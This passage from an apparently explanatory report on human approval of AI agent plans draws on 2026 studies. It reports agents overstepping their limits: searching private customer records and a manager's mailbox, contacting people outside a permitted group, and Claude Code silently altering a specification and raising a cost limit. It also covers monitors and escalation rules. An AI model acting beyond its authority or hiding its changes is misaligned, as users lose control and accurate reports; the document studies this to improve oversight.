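For Sam, an assumptions question might be "Why would one tax code suit all 240 purchases?" He could not answer it, which would at least give him a reason to stop. Restating the proposal would be easier, but he could do it perfectly without knowing it was wrong. Restatement may be more useful to Ruth. If someone she trusts asks what the care contract would commit her to, her answer may show which part needs explaining again. Failing to repeat it neatly should not count as proof that she lacks capacity.

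A second model could flag possible errors for the approver to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces FeedbackTrace, a test of this ability. It uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitoring model gets the session record without the objection and has to identify the decision the user should have had a chance to check.

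This is a sensible test for decisions that users care about and eventually notice. By design, it excludes mistakes that no user objected to, which could easily include the one in Sam's tax codes. It also tests only the monitor, so it doesn't measure whether an approver would act correctly on a warning. People given Chen and colleagues' explanations, which always included a correct verdict, still misjudged 12% of plans. That figure is optimistic because a real monitor will miss some errors and raise false alarms, and frequent false alarms may teach people to ignore it. Its warnings should therefore name the specific problem and the evidence for it. If the monitor finds nothing, the screen should not imply that the plan is safe.

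A warning is not enough for some errors, because a person can notice a problem without being able to fix it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate computers. The strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends that an expert approve the plan before execution in the highest-risk cases. For many other critical systems, it favors automatic planning with user involvement during execution, citing He and colleagues. Their experiment gives only modest support for this, since intervention during execution produced a significant benefit on one of six tasks. Intervention may also come too late if the first action sends money or discloses private information. The advice about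 experts is plausible, but the guide gives no data on how many bad plans experts would catch.

Referral should follow a fixed rule rather than depend on whether the approver feels unsure, because people in these experiments were often confident when they were wrong. Sam could set a rule that any change to a tax code goes to an accountant, who would need to see the 240 purchases, their old codes and the proposed code, but not the rest of the migration. Ruth's daughter could send any contract with a minimum term to an independent care adviser.

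## How often agents depart from the plans they declare

Even if an accountant checks every step of the agent's plan for moving Sam's accounts and finds nothing wrong, the check protects Sam only if the agent follows the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared the plans of three language models with what the models then did. On three of the four sets of test tasks, every model followed its plan in fewer than half of its runs. Many of those departures may have been harmless, and some may have been improvements.

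### Why agents change their plans

An agent writes its plan before it has seen most of what it will have to deal with. Ruth's agent, for example, wrote its plan before it learned that two mornings had no carer. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) similarly describes two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, working from a written specification. In three places the specification did not match the computer they were using, so both agents had to make corrections as they worked.

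Agents also depart from their plans when a step fails and they have to try something else or give up. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. Their main model, GPT-5 nano, completed every step in only 38.5% of plans, even when the plans came from experts' notes on what each task required. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. When it tried to open a web address directly, the page did not exist 32% of the time.

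Some first plans are incomplete. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) lists what a coding agent should work out before it changes a program. Averaged over six language models, Claude Code covered 79.7% of the expected points about where to make the change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and testing. Codex and another agent, OpenCode, covered less and showed the same decline across the three categories. Sam's plan has a similar gap because it does not cover records that the new software rejects.

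The design of many agents also makes departures easy. In ReAct, a common design, the model reads the latest result, reasons about it, chooses one action and repeats. The plan is part of the text the model reads at each step, but no software prevents the model from choosing an action outside the plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such a plan "advisory". They expect its influence to fade as error messages and file contents fill the text. When they repeated the plan to the agent every five steps, violations fell and the agent solved more problems.

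Following a plan closely helps only if the plan is good. Liu and colleagues found that a poor plan led to worse results than no plan at all. Adding sensible extra stages could also lower the success rate.

### Six kinds of deviation

The simplest way to check whether an agent followed its plan is to look for every planned step in the planned order. This check catches some kinds of deviation and misses others.

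| Kind | Example | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering steps | The agent books Ruth's care before paying her bills | Yes |
| Substituting a step | It books a different carer from the same agency | Only if the check looks for the carer's name |
| Adding a step | It asks five other care companies for prices | No |
| Omitting a step | Sam's agent cancels the old program without comparing the totals | Yes |
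| Changing the goal | Asked for accurate accounts, the agent settles for an import that finishes | Not if the steps stay the same |
| Exceeding authority | It reads Ruth's medical letters to choose times for her visits | Not if the planned steps also happen |

Exceeding authority overlaps with the other kinds of departure, because whether a change breaches authority depends on the terms of the approval as well as on what changed. Asking five companies for prices adds a step, and it also exceeds the agent's authority if the approval named the only companies it could contact. Booking another carer from the usual agency is a substitution, but the approval form for Ruth's daughter allowed it if Ruth had met the carer.

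Liu and colleagues measured three kinds of deviation separately. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software bugs. Its standard plan has four phases: find the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and test the fix. Their overall score combines three fractions:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that occurred, and POC is the share that occurred in the right order. PPF falls below 1 when the agent adds unplanned phases. The models differed in ways that the overall score alone does not show. Devstral-small followed the planned phases in order but often added others. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no phases, but it left some out or did them in the wrong order.

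Applying the formula to Sam's six steps shows why such a score cannot measure harm. If the agent omits the comparison of totals and does everything else in order, PPC and POC are both 5/6 and the score is 0.89. If it completes all six steps but also uploads his customer list to an outside service, PPF is 6/7 and the score rises to 0.95, even though the upload discloses the details of everyone who buys from him.

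### How many runs kept the declared plan

Oota and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, none of which is among the strongest models available. The tasks came from four benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems: 134 household tasks in a simulated home from ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, 204 of WebArena's website tasks, and 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each task with three random seeds because the same model can act differently each time.

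The model wrote a plan, which stayed in view while it ran a ReAct loop. Afterwards, a program removed any text from the plan that didn't describe an action and tried to match each remaining step to an action the agent had taken. A run passed if every step the program could check had a match in the declared order, even if the agent took extra actions between steps.

The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three models.

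| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out the lowest result, Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench. For WebArena, the paper's text gives a range of 66% to 69%, which is higher and narrower than the range in its table of results.

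Ruth's plan has five steps and Sam's has six. Agents kept to plans of four or five steps in 13% to 69% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, and to plans of six or seven steps in 4% to 64%. Some of this decline is expected because a longer plan has more steps at which an agent can depart from it. If an agent has the same chance p of carrying out each step in its proper place, and the steps are independent, it keeps to a plan of n steps with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.8, that is 51% for three steps, 33% for five and 11% for ten, which is close to the pattern on Mind2Web. The decline therefore does not show that agents follow each step less closely in a long plan. Runs were also limited to 24 actions, which left less room for long plans, and some of the categories for the longest plans contained few plans.

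Before writing a plan, the model had to choose one of four planning modes. A predefined plan is fixed before work starts, while a sequential plan can be revised after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and then into smaller steps, and a search plan sets out competing approaches. A model that departs from a sequential plan breaks no commitment, because the mode allows changes. But an approver would have good reason to rely on a predefined plan, and when DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 chose one on Mind2Web or SWE-bench, they kept to it in only 26% to 30% of runs.

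It is not always clear whether an agent has kept its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71%. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.35. The checking program agreed with each of them about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern. Ruth's daughter would have the same difficulty comparing a vague plan with a list of actions. The comparison would be easier if the plan included amounts, names and dates.

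A failed check is also weak evidence of harm. In one run, an agent planned to find a pillow, put it on the sofa and then look for a second. It found both pillows on an armchair, tried to take them together, and then made two trips. Nobody would need to know if Ruth's agent departed from its plan in that way.

### What enforcing a plan did

Oota and colleagues also built a separate program for each planning mode, so that the software controlled how the agent worked. The results for DeepSeek-V4 show the percentage of tasks completed:

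| Benchmark | Plan in view, not enforced | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| Mind2Web | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| WebArena | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |

For all three models, the best enforced mode completed more tasks than the unenforced plan on every benchmark. Only the predefined mode holds agents to their first plan, and it was the best of the four in just one of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so these results don't show that agents should stick to their first plan. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 did worse with a frozen plan than with one it could ignore. In the sequential mode, the software enforces a way of working that includes changing the plan. It carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the rest if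 necessary. This mode completed more tasks than the frozen plan in seven of the 12 combinations.

The search mode carries out up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and a model then picks the best result. Another problem is that a fresh start is not always possible outside a benchmark. Nobody can reset Ruth's bank account after a trial payment, or a care company's records after a trial booking. Sam's agent could use search for a trial import into an empty account, where a failed attempt would do no harm.

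The best mode is also known only afterwards. When DeepSeek-V4 chose its own mode, it completed 72.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 46.0% of WebArena tasks, slightly below its WebArena result without enforcement.

Reports that an agent completed its plan can mislead in the same way. On ALFWorld, agents in the sequential mode completed every step of every plan, while those with frozen plans completed all the steps in 54% to 73% of tasks. This is probably because the scoring instructions say to check an agent that openly revises its plan against the latest version. If Ruth's agent replaces "book her usual agency" with "book another company" and then does so, it has completed its current plan but not the one her daughter approved.

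On ALFWorld, how good a plan looked also barely predicted whether the agent completed the task. A separate model graded each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next, and the correlation between its grades and task completion never exceeded 0.18 in either direction.

### When replanning helps

Web agents did better when they changed their plans in a study by Aghzal and colleagues. If a step kept failing, the model could continue from the last successful step or write a new plan. After one such round, agents completed more steps and more tasks, although Gemini 2.5 Flash improved little.

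The new plans were also less like the ones people would write. In ordinary-language plans, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, and the share of the agent's steps with no human counterpart rose from 29.4% to 35.0%. Agents that used a formal planning language left out 2.2% of the human steps in their first plans and 14.5% in their revised plans. A revised plan can therefore work better but be harder for an approver to recognise, and it may drop a step the approver would have wanted. All three models in this study were small and cheap.

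*ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of an unfinished job could change. An agent first wrote a program to carry out a series of actions, and a language model reviewed the program as it ran, under one of three rules. Under the narrowest rule, the model could only let the program continue. Under the second, it could also edit details of the next action, such as a file name. Under the broadest, it could also replace the rest of the program. All the agents could still plan again once a program finished.

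| Tasks | Continue only | Edit details too | Replace the rest too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 file tasks, reviewer that reasons at length | 13 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| 20 file tasks, fast reviewer | 13 | 11–13 | 10–13 |
| 87 household tasks, either reviewer | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| 134 household tasks, fast reviewer | 134 | 134 | 127 |
| 585 tasks using phone-style apps | 414 | 413 | 416 |

The table shows the number of tasks completed. Freedom to replace the plan helped in some cases and did damage in others. It helped when an agent had to compile a contact list from student records in a limited number of actions, because the replacement program read the records in batches instead of opening them one at a time. On the 87 household tasks, however, it led to two more successes than letting the program continue and required almost 30 times as much output from the slower reviewer.

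In a separate test on the file tasks, Ning and colleagues allowed only one early review. The reviewer left the program unchanged in 391 of 432 decisions, including 25 in which its reply was malformed or the service failed. Letting the reviewer replace the program, rather than only edit details, did not change the final result in any of 216 comparisons.

An agent that keeps revising its plan can also undo a good change. In two failed attempts to organise files, the agent had already found a replacement that would have worked, but a later revision interrupted it. Ruth's agent could make a similar mistake by cancelling a suitable carer because another option appeared.

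### When an agent exceeds its authority

Cancelling a suitable carer is poor planning, but the agent may have had permission to do it, so breaches of authority need a separate count. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that exceed their permission when nobody has told them to or tried to trick them. It defines the boundary of an agent's authority as B = (D, T, S, H), where D is the data the agent may use, T the tools, S the scope of the task and H how long the agent may continue. Any action outside one of these limits counts as authorisation drift.

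In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and provides the contact details the agent needs. The agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. If its plan were "write the email", the agent would pass the check that Oota and colleagues used, because it completed the planned step and extra actions did not count against it.

Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks, each with an adequate permitted method and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. They tested 13 models, including these six:

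| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded authority | Completed it within authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also exceeded their authority most often. Llama-4-Maverick rarely exceeded its authority, but it also rarely completed its tasks. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without exceeding the agent's authority, so breaches were usually avoidable.

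These rates do not estimate how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Every task contained bait, and the team kept a task only if the agent took the bait in at least two of eight trial runs. Some boundaries were implicit, so an agent could cross one that no user had stated. When a person audited 20 of the finished tasks, the permitted method was feasible in only 70% of them. On the other hand, the software would have missed any breach that the designers had not anticipated.

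Collecting too much data was the most common breach for nearly every model, and it tended to happen early in a run. Under staged authorisation, Ruth's agent might therefore search all her email for one gas bill before her daughter had a plan to review. Breaches of scope and time came later, for example when an agent kept working after finishing what the user asked for. Ruth's agent would do this if it booked a fifth week of care because the first four had gone well.

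Making the agent plan first did not reliably keep it within its authority. Cao and colleagues tested four models with planning separated from execution. Qwen3.6-35B exceeded its authority in 8% of runs instead of 61%, but its success rate among runs that stayed within bounds fell from 94% to 23%. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four, exceeded its authority more often under this design.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

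Stronger models may follow plans more closely than those Oota and colleagues tested, but they also take on longer work. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code, averaged 31 to 54 actions per task, with more actions at higher reasoning settings. Even the lowest average exceeds the 24 actions that Oota and colleagues allowed. Longer tasks may need longer plans, which would give agents more steps to miss or change. But action counts don't show whether the plans were longer, because one planned step may take many actions.

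*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gives more direct evidence about recent models. It compares human research teams with 20 runs each of Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex. All registered a plan for a statistical analysis in advance. The agents planned more versions of the analysis than the people, but the people stayed closer to the number they had planned. This comparison measures how much of the planned work was done, but not whether the agents did it in order or kept within their authority.

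No one depended on the results of these experiments, so a failed run on Mind2Web or an unnecessary search in a simulated mailbox harmed nobody. Ruth's daughter therefore cannot use the number of deviations to estimate how often an agent would harm her mother. The deviations do give her reason to expect changes to a plan, some of which may come without notice.

Such changes can look ordinary, as they did in the gravitational wave project. Claude Code corrected all three errors in the specification without saying so, which let it finish without restarting. In a later run, it raised the limit on another model's output from 4,096 tokens (units of text) to 16,000. The resulting paper was more complete, but because companies usually charge for model output by the token, the change also raised the maximum cost of each request.

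## Which deviations should need renewed approval

Whether Claude Code should have asked before raising the other model's output limit depends on how designers decide which deviations are material. They can choose among four rules, which need different information and get different cases wrong.

| When the agent must ask | What the software needs | A case the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After every deviation | The approved plan and a log of actions | The agent books Ruth's visits before paying her bills, and her daughter has to approve the new order |
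| When a listed trigger applies | Types of action, a spending limit and sometimes the agent's confidence | Sam's default tax code costs nothing, is editable later and looks safe to the agent |
| On leaving an agreed range | Limits on money, people, data, tools and time | A care company raises its price by 10% three times, and each rise is within the range |
| Before it is too late to correct course | Deadlines, how soon a person can step in, and how reliable the information is | A stranger washes Ruth one morning, under a booking her daughter could have cancelled |

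### Every deviation

Requiring renewed approval for every deviation is the easiest rule to state. Software compares the log with the plan and sends any difference to the approver. But agents often depart from their plans, so the approver receives many requests, often about harmless changes.

The rule also misses changes that leave every step as written. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) judges a change by its effect on what the agent has authority to do, whether the change starts inside or outside the agent. Updating the agent's model or revising its memory can therefore matter as much as adding a step. *Anumati* (2026), a proposed consent system for agents, requires consent to be reassessed when the service changes its policy, the agent's capabilities change, or a different person becomes the principal. If the company behind Sam's agent replaced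 its model halfway through the import, the plan would read the same, but the rest of it would be carried out by a different system from the one Sam approved it for.

### Listed triggers

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a compact version of this rule. The agent escalates to a human if:

p_success < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

Here p_success is the estimated chance of success, τ is the lowest acceptable chance, and B is the amount the agent may spend without asking.

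Current products use parts of this rule. Wang and colleagues found that Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode ask for approval when an operation would leave a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Cursor estimates risk and asks above a threshold, while Claude Code checks commands against a list of dangerous patterns. Magentic-UI has a language model decide. According to Mozannar and colleagues, the model's instructions require approval when it is in doubt or before the agent types sensitive information into a website, but not before an ordinary search.

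Sorting actions by reversibility and impact requires deciding how fine the categories should be. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions and fine ones are a burden to maintain. A mistake can also become harder to reverse over time. Sam can edit a wrong tax code in a minute today, but once he has filed a return based on it, he has to correct the return as well.

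An agent's confidence is a poor trigger on its own. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. If τ were 70%, such an agent would rarely ask for approval. Confidence estimates still have some use, because *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that describing the consequences of errors in the prompt had no effect by itself, but helped reasoning models when they also had extended time to think. An agent can reasonably ask for approval when its confidence is low, but it should still ask when another trigger applies, however confident it is.

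### An agreed range

The approval form for Ruth's daughter already sets limits within which the agent can rearrange its work, and the agent asks before going beyond them. Cao and colleagues detect breaches of authority using limits on data, tools, scope and time, which would serve as headings for such a form. In their tests, when an agent exceeded its authority on a task at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of its runs on that task. A few trial runs could therefore show a designer where a limit needs enforcement.

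A vague range gives little protection. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested an agent that selected people from a contact database and wrote to them, under repeated pressure from the user. The agent contacted people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs when the stated purpose was specific, and in 13 of 15 when it was vague. Which actions the range covers also matters. In a shorter version of the test, the agent contacted the wrong people in only 2 of 15 runs, but in all 15 it made at least one search that dropped an authorised condition. A range that covered only messages would have missed most of those departures, while one that covered searches would have caught them before anyone received a message.

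Small changes can add up. Suppose Ruth's daughter lets the agent accept price rises of up to 10%. Three such rises take the rate from £28 an hour to £30.80, then £33.88, then £37.27, a total rise of 33%. Ruth now pays more than the £36 that prompted a request to her daughter. The remedy is to measure every change from the plan her daughter approved, not from the latest version, and to keep a running total.

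Agents can similarly carry old permissions into later activities that the user has not approved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures, reports this in 28 of 44 cases of overextended authority. Giving permissions an expiry date prevents some of this. The limits also need to be in software outside the agent, because an agent on a long task may condense its own history, which can discard safety limits that have not come up for a while (*The Horizon Gap*, 2026). Checking each action separately will not reveal gradual change. In simulations in *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026), such checks reported no violations while the agent's overall behaviour moved steadily away from its original pattern.

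### Losing the ability to correct course

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, propose a rule for agents that help manage a patient's care over time. They distinguish whether someone can undo an action (reversibility) from whether the patient's care can still return to an acceptable course (recoverability). Care may be recoverable after an irreversible action if other treatments and good monitoring remain, but it may not be recoverable after a reversible action if nobody notices the effects in time.

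They call the remaining opportunity for correction the recovery margin. It has at least three parts:

- **Biological reserve** is whether the patient's condition, and the time in which treatment works, still allow an effective correction.
- **Operational reserve** is whether monitoring, human review, contact with the patient and rescue can happen soon enough.
- **Epistemic reserve** is whether enough reliable information remains to recognise the problem and choose a response.

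Liu and Liu advise against combining these into one score, because a large reserve of one kind cannot make up for a dangerous shortage of another. For example, a patient may be physically well enough to treat, but that is little help if no clinician can reach them before the treatment stops working.

The framework has two boundaries. Care crosses the recoverability boundary when the acceptable ways of making a particular correction have effectively run out. The reauthorisation boundary should come earlier, at the point where a shrinking margin or changed conditions no longer justify letting the agent continue. For a task with a single deadline, the idea reduces to a sum. The agent's authority should narrow while

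time remaining ≥ time to detect + time to notify + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

still holds, with something to spare for uncertainty.

An agent that has caused a problem may also fail to notice it, so Liu and Liu put monitoring in a service separate from the part of the system that plans. This service compares medical records, test results and messages with a list of unfinished obligations, each with a deadline and a responsible person. It can detect an overdue test even when the agent has done nothing, which a check of the agent's actions would miss. The agent cannot change the thresholds, its own permissions or the evidence that an obligation is complete.

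Crossing the reauthorisation boundary automatically narrows the agent's permissions, because an alert alone would leave the agent free to carry on. Depending on the problem, the agent may keep limited powers to act, only make recommendations, or hand control to a human. Monitoring and record-keeping continue in each case. The agent regains its authority only when a human explicitly restores it for a stated scope and period, even if the indicator has already recovered.

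### The warfarin example

Warfarin slows blood clotting. Clinicians monitor its effect with a blood test called the INR, because too strong an effect can cause bleeding and too weak an effect can allow clots. Liu and Liu imagine a patient with stable results who is travelling when the next test is due. Under a protocol that a clinician has approved, the agent briefly postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was in the right range, and closes the task of contacting them.

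Each action could be defensible and none contains an obvious error, so rules that require renewed approval for irreversible or expensive actions might never apply. But closing the task may remove the only reminder about the postponed test, and perhaps nobody is responsible for rescheduling the test. The old result may also reassure the patient, although it becomes a less reliable guide to their condition each day.

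In the proposed design, the obligation to test the patient stays open after the agent closes its own task. The operational reserve shrinks when the patient is hard to reach, and the epistemic reserve shrinks as the test result ages. Once the test deadline is closer than a set buffer and nobody has confirmed where the test will happen or who will read it, the monitoring service narrows the agent's authority. The agent can still contact the patient, track the obligation and make recommendations, but it cannot postpone the test again or change a dose. This restriction applies only to the agent and is not an instruction to the patient to stop taking warfarin.

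The system then sends the record to the clinic that manages the drug, and to a backup service if the clinic does not accept it in time. A clinician must work out what has happened and accept responsibility for the test, not just acknowledge the alert. The clinician then arranges testing or urgent care as needed, and decides whether the agent may resume.

Liu and Liu have not tested their framework in practice, and they present its indicators and thresholds as proposals that need validation. They accept that it could create too many escalations or lead clinicians to approve requests by habit. It may also add little to short tasks that already end with a clinician's review. Their most persuasive argument, for now, is that individually defensible steps can combine into unsafe care. It is still unclear whether recovery margins would detect such combinations better than an ordinary reminder system.

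### Why a clinician's approval is not the patient's

Renewed approval can involve two decisions. A clinician decides whether continued use of the agent is medically justified, and the patient decides whether care delivered with the agent's help remains acceptable. One decision does not determine the other, because a patient may be happy for an agent to adjust their dose when doing so is unsafe, or may refuse an arrangement that every clinician considers safe.

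Liu and Liu would let patients ask for human review, refuse certain kinds of delegated action, or withdraw permission, without having to go through the agent. The lack of an immediately available human replacement does not count as continued consent. Routine adjustments should not need new formal consent.

Ruth's care contract involves the same two questions. A care adviser could say that the new company is competent and that twelve weeks is a normal term. Ruth, or her daughter on her behalf, would still have to decide whether to accept the contract.

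### When a review is worth its cost

None of the four rules takes account of whether the approver would notice a problem. A simple test can. Suppose the agent has proposed a change, and let:

- p be the chance that the change is harmful;
- L be the loss avoided if the approver stops a harmful change;
- d be the detection rate;
- c be the cost of the review;
- w be the cost of waiting for it;
- f be the chance that the approver rejects a good change;
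- G be the loss from rejecting one.

If nobody reviews the change, the expected loss is pL. If somebody does, the review and the wait cost c + w, the approver misses some harmful changes, at an expected cost of p(1 − d)L, and rejects some good ones, at an expected cost of (1 − p)fG. Review is worthwhile when this second total is smaller than pL, which simplifies to:

p·d·L > c + w + (1 − p)·f·G

The following numbers are illustrative and based on a 2% chance of harm, a $2,000 loss if harm occurs, a 5% chance of rejecting a good change, and a $40 loss if that happens.

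| | Detection rate 50% | Detection rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | $20 | $4 |
| Cost of review | $4 | $4 |
| Cost of waiting | $5 | $5 |
| Expected loss from rejecting good changes | About $2 | About $2 |
| Total cost | About $11 | About $11 |
| Is review worthwhile? | Yes | No |

The two cases differ only in the reviewer. With these numbers, review is worthwhile if the approver recognises more than about 27% of harmful changes. Participants in the plan-then-execute experiment recognised about 13% of faulty plans.

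Failing the test does not mean that the agent should go ahead, because the test only compares reviewing the change with allowing it unreviewed. A designer can also forbid the change. In this example, an unreviewed change has an expected benefit of $39.20 (a 98% chance of gaining $40) and an expected loss of $40, so it is slightly worse than keeping to the original plan. With a weak approver, the best choice is therefore to forbid the change or find a better reviewer.

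The test can also fail if software applies it to each change separately. If the $2,000 risk is split into ten changes, each with a tenth of the loss and benefit, reviewing one at a 50% detection rate avoids an expected loss of $2 and costs about $9, so nobody reviews any of them. Reviewing all ten together would avoid an expected loss of $20 and cost about $11, assuming it takes no longer than reviewing one. The software therefore also needs to use the running total that protects a range from small price rises.

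*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes a similar calculation, comparing the expected cost of acting on a robot's own diagnosis of a fault with that of asking a person. In its example, if the robot is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The robot should switch from asking to acting at 59% accuracy, or at 24% if the cost of each question doubles. If the cost of each question is high enough, the robot should never ask.

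The burden of a request, c, also depends on how it is written. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) penalizes an agent more for questions that are demanding or poorly justified, and limits how many it may ask. Ruth's daughter would have to find the contract before she could answer even a short question like "Approve the new care company?" A clear comparison of prices and terms lowers c and may raise d.

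Waiting for approval can save time overall, because an early check can prevent rework. *When Should Users Check?* used a model of the trade-off between waiting and rework to choose when to ask for confirmation during a task. Task time fell by 13.54% compared with confirmation only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the earlier checks.

Nobody will know p or d precisely, so the test is most useful for finding out which estimate matters. If a change passes at every plausible detection rate, the agent should ask for renewed approval. If the result depends on whether d is 10% or 50%, the designer should find out how well approvers detect that kind of fault before relying on them.

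### Harms that money does not capture

Ruth's distress when a stranger arrives to wash her is hard to quantify, and so is her loss of privacy when five companies learn that she needs care. Any figure for L would be made up, yet a low one would make review look unnecessary and a very high one would make every change need approval. A fixed limit is more honest for harms of this kind. Ruth's daughter could require approval for any new person entering the house, regardless of the calculation.

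The test also adds together burdens that fall on different people. Ruth's daughter has to read the requests, while Ruth bears any harm that results if nobody does. A busy relative, or a company that pays its reviewers, could set c high and justify fewer checks, leaving Ruth at greater risk. People who rely on the plan have interests too. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) applies a penalty to each changed action because others may have arranged their own work around it. A carer who has kept Monday morning free has some claim to be told before the agent cancels.

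Finally, the test treats approval only as a way to catch mistakes. In Ruth's case, approval may also make the decision legitimate. Even if her daughter had at most a 10% chance of spotting a bad care contract, the agent would still need her permission to sign one. If she is unlikely to spot a bad contract, that is a reason to give her an adviser rather than leave her out.

### What the agent should do while it waits

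Once the agent has asked, it should stop the action in question and anything that depends on it. Tewari calculates that if a randomly chosen action in a plan of n actions fails, an average of 1 + R/n actions need rechecking, where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends, directly or indirectly, on the other. If each of Sam's six steps depends on the one before, that average is 3.5. Ruth's twelve visits are separate chains, each with a booking, a calendar entry and a reminder, so the average is two. A question about one visit need not delay the other eleven.

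While it continues unaffected work, the agent should keep the choice open as far as its existing permission allows. It could check whether the usual agency has had a cancellation. It should not pay the new company a deposit to hold the place, because the deposit is part of what it is asking about. For the same reason, Sam's agent should not import the 240 purchases with the default code and offer to change them later.

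A request should state when the agent needs an answer and what will happen without one. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for controlling agents in companies. The software suspends an action until someone decides. If the request expires, the software ends the action or keeps holding it, but never lets it proceed. Holding an action can still do harm if a deadline passes, so the agent should keep track of the deadline and contact the backup approver before it passes.

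*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives auditors rules for deciding whether an agent had permission. An instruction to implement a plan covers edits within its named scope, but not publishing the result. An enthusiastic question doesn't count as approval, and neither does the agent's guess about what the user wants. The agent also can't excuse an unauthorised act by reporting it clearly, asking for approval afterwards, or judging that the user was in a hurry.

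When approval arrives, the agent should check that the facts have not changed since it asked. If the care company has raised its price from £36 to £39, the approval no longer matches the purchase.

### When an emergency justifies acting first

In the value-of-review test, w is very large in an emergency. If waiting would do more harm than review could prevent, acting first has the lower expected harm. But an agent that estimates w for itself could treat any inconvenient delay as an emergency. People should define the emergencies beforehand, along with what the agent may do in each.

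Suppose Ruth's heating fails on a January night. Her daughter could have agreed in advance that if the house falls below 16°C and neither she nor her brother answers within 30 minutes, the agent may pay up to £150 for an emergency engineer. That rule covers a repair that night but not a new boiler, even if the engineer recommends one, because portable heaters could keep Ruth warm while her daughter decides.

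Outside such rules, an agent is justified in acting before it gets approval only if serious harm is close, nobody with authority can answer in time, and it takes the smallest step that will prevent the harm. Calling an ambulance should never need approval. Stopping an action is usually safer than starting one. The agent should report what it did at once, and its extra authority should end when the danger does. The immediate-hazard exception in research works similarly.

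In Liu and Liu's framework, a critical deterioration goes straight to the urgent-care service without waiting for routine reauthorisation, but the agent gains no wider powers to treat the patient. In most emergencies for someone like Ruth, the agent should likewise use its freedom to act before getting approval mainly to reach a person who can help.

### Ruth's contract and Sam's tax codes

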